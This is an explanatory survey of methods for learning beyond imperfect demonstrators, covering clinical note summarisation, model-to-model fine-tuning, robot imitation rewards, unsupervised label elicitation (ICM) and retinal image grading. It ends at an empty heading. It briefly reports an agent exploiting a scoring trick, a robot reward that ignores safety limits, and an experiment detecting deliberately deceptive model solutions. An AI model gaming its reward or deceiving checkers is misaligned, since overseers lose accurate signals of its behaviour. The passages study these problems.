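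It is less clear how often real summaries break this condition. MIMIC-III is incomplete, so some statements count as ungrounded only because the database lacks the supporting note. A hospital that gave its model the whole record would have fewer such statements, though some would still come from unrecorded conversations. Groundedness is also hard to judge. When Chung and colleagues asked clinicians whether the records supported individual claims, agreement was 88.5% for claims from summaries written by a language model but only 73.3% for claims from those written by people.

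### Undoing the unsupported edits

One remedy is to remove whatever the model could not have known from the demonstrations. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) tested this with 100 training examples from which people had removed unsupported statements by hand. Jeong and colleagues automated this removal. In their filter, GPT-5.5 reads the draft, the edited version and all the earlier notes, then lists and classifies the individual edits. The filter reverses the ungrounded edits by deleting what they added, restoring what they removed or putting back the original wording. This keeps the rest of the clinician's work on the note, unlike a filter that discards doubtful labels.

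The researchers tried reversing different shares of the ungrounded edits for Qwen:

| Training | Match with clinicians | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| All edits kept | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reversed | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.21 |
| 50% reversed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| 75% reversed | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
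| All reversed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Reversing all of them restored nearly all the lost accuracy and made the summaries only slightly less like the clinicians'. That small loss of similarity is not very surprising, since the researchers had already removed unsupported statements from the summaries used for comparison. But the filtered model's summaries were also longer than the original model's, at 220 words instead of 109, and almost as large a share of their claims had support, so the model had learned to include more of what was in the notes. Nurse practitioners found the filtered model's summaries at least as well grounded as the original model's in nine out of 10 admissions.

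The filter worked even though its judgements of groundedness matched clinicians' only 75% to 80% of the time. Its quality still matters, because Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.85 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the classifying and filtering instead of GPT-5.5. Removing personal edits as well gave mixed results, and the nurse practitioners rated the resulting summaries less well grounded than the original model's in four out of 10 admissions. This may be because GPT-5.5 could barely distinguish personal edits from others, agreeing with experts on only 13 out of 25.

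Mammadov and colleagues apply the same idea to the teacher. They train it to act only on information that the student can also observe, so it has to find a method the student can use. The student then succeeded every time in the corner experiment.

### Copying a stronger model's successful runs

A demonstrator can also be a poor match for the learner when both have the same information. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the learner and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the demonstrator on seven kinds of office and programming task, such as auditing a payroll or finding faulty sensor readings.

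Yu and colleagues first improved the small model's harness (the instructions, tools and automatic checks around it). An automated search proposed changes and kept those that helped Qwen succeed. They then fine-tuned Qwen on Gemini's successful runs in the same harness, mixed with some of Qwen's own.

| Model | Success in original harness | Success in adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 93.6% |
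| Qwen before fine-tuning | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen after copying Gemini | 35.5% | 63.1% |

In the adapted harness, copying a better model made Qwen worse on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points. The same method helped in the original harness, so the method alone doesn't explain the decline. A second small model, Gemma 4, also got worse when the researchers repeated the experiment on one task.

Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen learned Gemini's way of planning without the ability to carry it out. The search had fitted the harness to Qwen's step-by-step habits, and copying Gemini disrupted them. In one payroll audit, the fine-tuned model produced the right output but opened the same file view 29 times and never declared the task finished, so it scored zero. The original Qwen had completed the same task in 14 to 20 steps. The original harness had not been fitted to Qwen's habits, so there,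 what Qwen learned from Gemini outweighed the damage to its planning.

There is good evidence that Qwen did learn something. It used the harness's instructions for multi-step calculations in 76.1% of its runs, up from 30.8%. Planning mistakes also rose from 1.1% of its failures to 14.6%, but they probably don't account for the whole decline. Failures rose from 22% of runs to about 37%, and planning mistakes explain only about five of those 15 percentage points. Failures from missing knowledge fell slightly as a share of all failures, from 46.2% to 44.5%, but because there were more failures overall, they seem to have risen from roughly 10% of runs to 16%.

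The researchers got better results by letting Qwen attempt the tasks itself. For each failed run, an automated process found the step where Qwen went wrong and had a stronger model rewrite only that step. Fine-tuning on these corrected runs and some of Qwen's own successes gave a success rate of 79.7%, and planning mistakes still made up less than 2% of failures. The gain over 78.0% barely exceeds the variation between repeated runs, so the main benefit was avoiding the damage. Most of each corrected run was Qwen's own work, which preserved its planning but left it less to learn from Gemini.

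## Robots that can do more than the person steering them

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a small model copied plans it couldn't carry out. Robots often have the opposite problem. The person demonstrating knows what to do, but the controls let them use only some of the robot's abilities.

In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that people steer with a game controller. Each button either moves the gripper along one axis or opens or closes it. To reach a cube that is ahead, to the left and below, a person must make three separate movements, although the arm can move along all three axes at once.

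SFT, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, reproduces these detours because nothing in its loss favours speed. Combining demonstrations from many people doesn't help, because the controller forces the same kind of detour on everyone, so the error is systematic. Li and colleagues therefore use the demonstrations only to learn what people were trying to achieve, and let the robot work out for itself how to achieve it.

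### A reward for getting closer

The demonstrators' routes are slow, but they all end at the goal, so the later part of a demonstration is generally closer to success than the earlier part. The method trains a network, $f$, to estimate this closeness from the situation alone, such as the positions of the gripper and the cube. In a demonstration of $T$ steps, the target for the situation at step $t$ is $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is a number slightly below 1. The robot then learns by trial and error, and its reward for each move is the increase in closeness:

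$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation before the move and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation after it. The demonstrators' actions don't appear in the reward, so a movement that no demonstrator could make is still rewarded if it brings the goal closer.

A robot looking for shortcuts soon reaches situations that no demonstration contains. An earlier method with the same reward gave all of these a target of zero, which discourages shortcuts. Li and colleagues estimate their values as follows:

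1. Run the network several times with random parts switched off. If its estimates for a situation vary no more than they do for the demonstrated situations, treat the situation as familiar.
2. Find stretches of the robot's own attempts that start and end in familiar situations.
3. Fill in the values between the two ends as if the robot had made steady progress.
4. Give everything else a target of zero. Early in training, do the same with most of the filled-in values, because the estimates are still unreliable.

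Suppose the goal is three squares right and three squares down from the start. The demonstrator can move only horizontally or vertically, and goes right three times and then down three times. A robot that can move diagonally needs three moves instead of six, and passes through two squares that the demonstrator didn't visit.

If $\delta$ is 0.9, the start has a value of $0.9^6 = 0.53$ and the goal a value of 1. The robot's three moves made as much progress as six demonstrated steps, so the interpolation counts each move as two steps. The unfamiliar squares get values of $0.9^4 = 0.66$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

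The rewards on any route from start to goal add up to the same total, 0.47, because each reward is the difference between two successive values. The shorter route is better only because reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards. The table assumes that each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less.

| Route | Values along the route | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, six moves | 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 1 | 0.35 |
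| Diagonal, unfamiliar squares set to zero | 0.53, 0, 0, 1 | 0.28 |
| Diagonal, unfamiliar squares interpolated | 0.53, 0.66, 0.81, 1 | 0.42 |

With zeros, the robot would prefer the demonstrator's detour. With interpolation, it prefers the diagonal.

### From a grid to a real arm

Li and colleagues used five tasks: crossing a grid, steering through a maze, picking up an object, pushing an object, and lifting a cube with the arm described above. In the first four, the demonstrators were programs working under artificial limits. They compared their method with others, including behaviour cloning, two methods that reward the robot for being indistinguishable from the demonstrator in its behaviour, one that adds noise to demonstrations and learns to prefer the less noisy ones, and the earlier progress reward without interpolation.

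On a larger version of the grid, the demonstrator took 32 moves and the shortest possible route took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 moves, and every other method averaged more than 32. But the new method depended on careful settings, and its average rose to 33.5 when the researchers pretrained the network on the demonstration for ten rounds instead of two.

In the maze, where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the full acceleration, the new method cut the average from 264 steps to 103. The earlier method, which also rewarded progress, already averaged 113, so most of the improvement came from rewarding progress and only a little from interpolation. Adding a penalty for each step to the earlier method did not make it as fast. Accelerating harder was not enough either, since one of the imitation methods exceeded the demonstrators' limit at every step but reached the goal only 51% of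 the time.

For the arm, people used the game controller to record 550 demonstrations in simulation, and the researchers then transferred the trained policies to the real arm. With behaviour cloning, the arm took about 100 seconds to pick up the cube. Li and colleagues report 11 seconds for their own method in the published abstract and 12 in the paper itself. They call this ten times faster, but by these figures it is about eight or nine times faster. The other methods failed to learn the task. The task was easy in some respects, since the cube was always in one of three positions and the robot received its coordinates instead of camera images.

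Some evidence suggests that learned estimates of progress also help with more complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot with such an estimate, and the robot did better on both tasks than it did with SFT. A method that copied people's corrections of the robot's mistakes did worse than training on the original demonstrations alone, and often made the robot hesitant.

### Learning the goal from a ranking

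Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It doesn't automatically let a robot outperform its demonstrator, because the usual approach looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal. A robot that maximises this reward will behave much like the demonstrator. Inferring the reward is also difficult because many different rewards fit the same behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero.

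Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got around both problems by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward $r$ that predicts the ranking. The probability it gives to demonstration $j$ being better than demonstration $i$ is

$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}$$

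where each sum runs over the situations in that demonstration. If the better players of a game clear more bricks, the reward will favour clearing bricks, and a robot can then clear more than any of them did. This requires someone who can tell better attempts from worse ones, but nobody has to be good at the game.

Brown and colleagues took demonstrations of eight Atari games from partly trained programs. Their method, T-REX, beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. It scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. T-REX got a huge score in Q\*bert even though its learned reward matched the real score poorly, because it found a repeatable scoring trick that no demonstration contained. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the method learned the goal.

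T-REX also learned from demonstrations by novice human players, ranked by their true scores, and beat the best of these demonstrations in three games out of five. When online workers ranked the programs' demonstrations instead, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight.

### Good enough, or nearly right

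Two methods from 2025 replace a full ranking with assumptions about the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people demonstrate behaviour they find acceptable, not the best possible. A beginner may be content to land a simulated spacecraft without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky.

The learner should therefore do at least as well as the demonstrator in every respect that might matter, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. If it does, the demonstrator should find the result acceptable however they weigh these costs against each other. For each cost $k$, the training penalty is

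$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k - \tilde f_k) + 1\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the learner's cost, $\tilde f_k$ is the demonstrator's, and $\alpha_k$ sets the required margin. If $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the demonstrator lands 2 metres from the pad, the penalty disappears only when the learner lands within 1 metre. Poor demonstrations soon stop influencing training because the learner already beats them comfortably.

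When trained on landings by non-experts using a game controller, one version of Shah and colleagues' method averaged 193 points, compared with 173 for the people. All the comparison methods, including T-REX, had negative scores. But four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, and the best human landing scored 303, so this is fairly limited evidence that the method can surpass people.

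Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all demonstrators intend the same thing and that each action is close to the one they meant. Their method lets the robot choose any action within a set radius of the demonstrated one, and trains it to choose consistently. Suppose three people in almost the same situation push a joystick to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a radius of 0.2, only 0.5 is close enough to all three, so the robot learns 0.5.

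Twenty people each spent two minutes steering a robot arm to play air hockey, and sometimes missed the puck. The robot trained with this method hit the puck more often than robots trained with three other forms of behaviour cloning, and took less time per hit. Unlike the methods of Li and colleagues and Brown and colleagues, this method doesn't require the robot to practise the task, which is useful when practice is slow or dangerous.

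The method is also less ambitious. If the controller makes everyone steer too slowly, the method does not favour the faster actions within the radius. Sagheb and Losey warn that too large a radius can make the robot perform worse than plain copying. The method also works less well when there are several good ways to do something, such as passing an obstacle on either side, or when the demonstrators have different goals.

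### When nobody reaches the goal

Li and colleagues' method needs demonstrations that end in success, which people can't always provide. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had people steer robots through three delicate tasks: carrying a plate of small tomatoes, standing a marker pen upright and pouring wine. With ordinary controls, they succeeded at most once in ten attempts, so there were hardly any completed routes from which to measure progress.

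The operators could still explain what went wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. Song and colleagues had a coding agent write rules that block or adjust movements likely to cause such failures, and revise the rules after each round of attempts. With the best rules, the operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Robots trained on the resulting data succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with the same rules still active.

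Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model to predict people's goals from their behaviour, including behaviour that fails to achieve those goals. On simulated robot tasks, the model inferred goals from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. However, no method can distinguish two goals from behaviour alone if both would lead to the same behaviour.

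### Detours that people make on purpose

A robot that looks for shortcuts may also remove a detour taken for a good reason. In the grid example, the demonstrator might have kept to the edge because the floor in the middle was wet. The demonstration would look the same, and the robot would learn to cut across the wet floor. Slowness can be deliberate too. Li and colleagues list hardware safety among the reasons for limiting demonstrators' movements, but their reward has no term that would make the robot respect such a limit.

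Knowing what the demonstrator could have done helps in interpreting what they did. A detour that the controller forced on someone is little evidence of what they wanted, but one they could easily have avoided probably had a purpose. That purpose may still be unclear. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same path, and that methods for inferring them usually look for the smallest set that explains it well.

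Constraints learned from a less capable demonstrator can also be too strict. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that when an expert steers around a tree, methods that infer constraints from demonstrations learn the region in which the expert could no longer avoid hitting the tree, which is larger than the tree itself. A robot with better brakes could safely enter part of that region.

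Asking people is often the simplest solution. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of carrying coffee past a laptop, where demonstrations may not show whether the distance to the laptop matters. The robot identifies what the demonstrations leave unclear and asks for new ones to clarify it. Real users gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained what it was unsure about. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly combines demonstrations of how to do the task with spoken or written instructions that can specify what matters.

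### Progress in advice and prose

It is much harder to say how close a half-written letter of advice is to being good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks with a specific end state. If it measured a letter's progress by the number of words left to write, it would favour the shortest letter and might leave out a warning the reader needed.

Inferring a reward can work for some text tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares SFT with a reward learned from the same demonstrations. With the best version of the learned reward, three small language models scored about 14 to 16 points higher on school mathematics than with SFT. On general-knowledge and medical questions, the same version scored between about four points lower than SFT and less than two points higher. Those questions also have definite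 answers, so a clear goal is evidently not enough for the method to work well. Perhaps they depend more on knowledge, which a better reward can't supply.

Creative writing has no single right answer, as *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) points out. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward for writing by training a model to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models. This avoids having to define progress, but it relies on writers who are better than the model, so it helps little when the only available demonstrators are worse.

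## Training a model on its own consistent answers instead of human labels

If weak labels work mainly by bringing out what a large model already knows, they may be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another. The result isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill, but nothing outside the model confirms that the labels are correct.

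### Scoring a set of labels

ICM starts with a pretrained model and a collection of claims that are true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". It gives each possible set of labels, $D$, a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D_{-i}$ is all the other claims with their labels. The model reads $D_{-i}$ in its prompt and predicts the label of $x_i$. The sum, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest, for example when all the labels follow a rule that the model recognises. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

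The score has to penalise contradictions because labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels very predictable. The researchers supply simple rules for finding contradictions. For instance, two solutions to the same mathematics problem can't both be right if their final answers are different numbers.

Take four claims:

1. The Nile is longer than the Thames.
2. The Thames is longer than the Nile.
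3. Everest is higher than Mont Blanc.
4. Mont Blanc is higher than Everest.

The rule is that exactly one claim in each pair is true. The probabilities in the table are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
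| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The all-true set is the most predictable, but it loses because it contains two contradictions. The third set is right about rivers and wrong about mountains, so no simple rule explains it. The second set is wrong about everything but perfectly consistent, so logic alone could not separate it from the correct set. The model can infer the reversed rule from the other labels, but less easily than the correct one, because in ordinary text the word "true" usually goes with true claims.

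### Searching for a better set

Two thousand claims have far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so ICM builds up one set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, usually an unlabelled one that a consistency rule links to a labelled one. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
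4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
6. When the search ends, fine-tune the model on the labels.

In step 5, a change that lowers the score by 1 is kept 61% of the time when $T$ is 2, but only 14% of the time when $T$ is 0.5. This lets the search escape from a poor set early on and makes it stricter later.

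Suppose claims 1 and 2 already have the right labels, but claim 4 was randomly given the wrong label, "true", at the start. The search picks claim 3, and the model labels it "true", which creates a contradiction. The first and third rows of the table are the consistent options, and the first has the higher score, so the search changes claim 4 to "false". The search can therefore fix early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately.

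### Three tasks where nobody's labels were needed

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models. In TruthfulQA, the model judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K, it judges solutions to school math problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The table also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that searches the model's internal state for a pattern that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation.

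| Task | Before training | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM did as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. On Alpaca, it beat fine-tuning on crowdsourced labels. One person labeled each comparison in that training data, while the reference standard was a majority vote of four people, so some of ICM's advantage may come from random errors in the individual labels. Fine-tuning on the majority vote of several people would have been a harder baseline.

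The researchers thought these results looked too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

They also compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, and ICM's worked much better. By contrast, Burns and colleagues had found that a weak supervisor's mistakes did more damage than random ones. One possible reason is that ICM's mistakes are the model's own, so training on them adds no new errors, whereas random mistakes conflict with what the model has already learned and make the intended concept harder to recognise.

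### A task that people do badly

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task at which models far exceed people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five experienced readers, all native speakers, were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs, and only 53.8% of their labels for the 48 training pairs were correct. With ICM's labels as examples in its prompt, the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels and clearly better than with the readers' labels.

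The readers' labels never contradicted each other, but nearly half were wrong. This is barely better than chance, so the labels are a very weak human baseline.

Much of the model's skill was also available without ICM. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the untrained model scored about 75% on this task, not the 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may partly explain the difference. Llama normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in one makes the model likely to produce a number next. For example, it continued "The capital of France is", followed by an extra space, with a distance in kilometres.

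### An assistant trained without human preferences

Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant from a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. They used ICM to label pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from the high-quality human labels Anthropic uses for its commercial models.

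Another Anthropic reward model gave the two assistants the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and coding because those subjects have clear answers.

The examples were too long for the model to read thousands at once, so the researchers changed the search. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, had it relabel the remaining part, and settled contradictions in favour of its most confident prediction. Ye and colleagues' label refinement also relabels examples with a model that has not trained on them, but needs a weak judge to choose between the old and new answers.

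Good human labels still helped, especially for the stronger model. With 5,000 pairs, ICM's reward model was slightly better than the human-labelled one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average for Claude Sonnet 4. On two difficult tests, nearly all the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. ICM did better when human labels were scarce, and Sonnet 4 trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs beat Sonnet 4 trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6%.

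### How much of the method is necessary

Simpler methods do almost as well on the original tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model the format and subject of the task but not the answers. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many correct labels. They then added bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

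Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. The simpler methods never calculate it, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, since the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one. On Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every claim the same label without the step that removes contradictions.

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed some of the correct labels. When several answers to a question had the same correct label, the rule required ICM to give them all the same label. One question asks for Europe's biggest city that does not host a national government, and the dataset has four answers with the same correct label, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. They can't all be the biggest, so the model can infer from the rule that all four are wrong. The 90.9% on this task is therefore not a fully unsupervised result.

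ICM may not be able to replace correct labels when the training set is large. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to the accuracy of guessing. The researchers' explanation is that large training sets teach a model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size, but the same explanation would apply to it.

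They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the best point would have required correct labels, as with Burns and colleagues' students.

### Coherent answers to the wrong question

A set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still reflect something other than what the developers wanted. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing at this person's preferences, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

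That failure is easy to accept because no reader could have guessed the preference either. Labels that follow a definite but unintended rule are more worrying. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* who had replicated the method reported that, on everyday moral dilemmas, the labels settled into two groups. The model described one as restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as assertiveness, duty and moral risk-taking. The labels tracked a real difference between the choices, but not whether they were right or wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, also apply ICM to moral judgement, where correct labels are hard to construct because moral frameworks differ.

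Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the problem systematically. They tested bootstrapping, along with CCS and similar methods, but not ICM. In one experiment, the model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how noticeable the distraction is to the model.

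Another experiment used politicians' statements and other public claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether each statement was accurate, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Bootstrapping did better on a set of online comments, where the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit. It was the only method whose labels matched explicitness noticeably better than toxicity.

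The methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. Real use would provide no correct labels to reveal any of these failures, so they could go unnoticed until they caused serious harm.

### Why coherence might lead to the truth

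ICM works surprisingly often for a method that never sees a correct label. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set:

$$\chi = \log_2 p(a_1) + \log_2 p(a_2 \mid a_1) + \dots + \log_2 p(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

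In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest have mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. A model that picks the most probable sauce for each food separately will never choose mayonnaise, because mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, and so the most coherent.

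Choosing the coherent pair raises the chance that both answers are right from 17.5% to 30%, but lowers each answer's own chance of being right from 35% to 30%. Coherence is therefore a way to find the set of answers most likely to all be right, which may not include the most likely answer to each question.

A more probable set of answers also takes fewer bits to describe: 1.74 for mayonnaise on both, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. This connects coherence to regularization, the practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a model doesn't merely memorise its training examples. Qiu and colleagues prove that if $N$ of the questions have known answers, then with probability $1-\delta$, a set's accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those $N$ by at most

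$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the difference is at most 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and at most 11 points for one that takes 10 bits. So coherent answers that fit the known cases are more likely to be right on other cases.

This guarantee depends on known answers, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that pretraining supplies them indirectly because the model has already learned from a huge amount of text. They prove that one lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model judging coherence is as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers, which favours pretrained models. But a better worst-case guarantee doesn't make a method better in practice, and they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularization.

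Another difference between ICM's score and coherence matters for the objection. ICM's score measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, whereas coherence measures how well each answer can be predicted from only those before it. Suppose a conspiracy theory consists of two claims that people always accept or reject together, and 1% accept them. Accepting both has a coherence of −6.6, and rejecting both has a coherence of almost 0. In either case, each label predicts the other perfectly, so ICM gives both sets the same score for mutual predictability. Some philosophers worry similarly about beliefs that justify each other in a circle.

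In reply to the objection, Qiu and colleagues argue that a false set of answers usually conflicts with something else the model has learned. They tested this by having a very small model judge GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had been asked to make deceptive. When the small model judged solutions one at a time, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable than the honest ones, but the honest ones were more consistent with solutions to related problems. Because GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, the test may not show how well the method catches other kinds of deception.

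They also accept that the search may settle on something coherent but false unless the truth fits the pretrained model's expectations better than the model's average answer does. This is most likely on subjects where most people make the same mistake. ICM removes the demonstrators from the last stage of training, but the model's expectations still come from what people wrote, including their systematic errors.

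Pushing coherence too far can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and then repeatedly rewrite each answer in light of the others. After 2,048 rounds, the model was answering the science questions in the style of the emotional ones. It described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this setup as their example because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

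### What people still have to do

People still have to decide what the labels should be about. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that ICM doesn't remove the need for a task description or a constitution (a written list of principles for the model), because it gives developers only limited control over how the model behaves. They suggest having people write the principles and using ICM to label which of two responses follows each principle better. A reward model trained on those labels can then guide the assistant.

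Someone also has to check that the model has understood the principles as their authors meant them. A person who reads the labels for the moral dilemmas might notice that they separate caution from boldness, even without knowing the right answer to every dilemma. Checking is harder in subjects where people can't tell a true answer from one that merely sounds right. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said the method's value would depend on cases where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. In such cases, the labels that please a human checker could be just as coherent as the true ones.

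## Grading eye photographs for diabetic damage: ordinary graders, specialists and adjudication

Developers who train a model on ordinary people's labels can still check it against better ones. Some of the most careful work on this concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a model on more than 1.6 million eye photographs with ordinary grades. For a few thousand other photographs they used adjudication, in which experts who disagree follow a set procedure to settle on one answer. The model is old now, but the study, published in a journal in 2018, measured unusually clearly how ordinary grades, specialists' grades, majority votes and adjudicated grades differ.

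### Five grades, and why graders differ

The graders used an international scale with five grades: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (when abnormal new blood vessels grow). Screening programmes often refer patients graded moderate or worse to an eye specialist, so the line between mild and moderate matters most.

A single dot can determine which side of that line an eye falls on. A microaneurysm is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and a small haemorrhage can look much like one. If nothing else is wrong, a microaneurysm means a grade of mild and a haemorrhage means moderate. Dust on the lens can look like either. The definitions also leave gaps, and Krause and colleagues' specialists at first disagreed about whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe.

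Earlier studies had found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, a study from Singapore, attributes such disagreement to uneven expertise, a lack of standard training, and flat photographs that show only part of the retina. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined errors in China's national screening programme. Graders who referred an eye with no retinopathy most often did so because of severe short-sightedness, and those who passed a referable eye had most often overlooked scars from laser treatment.

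### What discussion found that a vote missed

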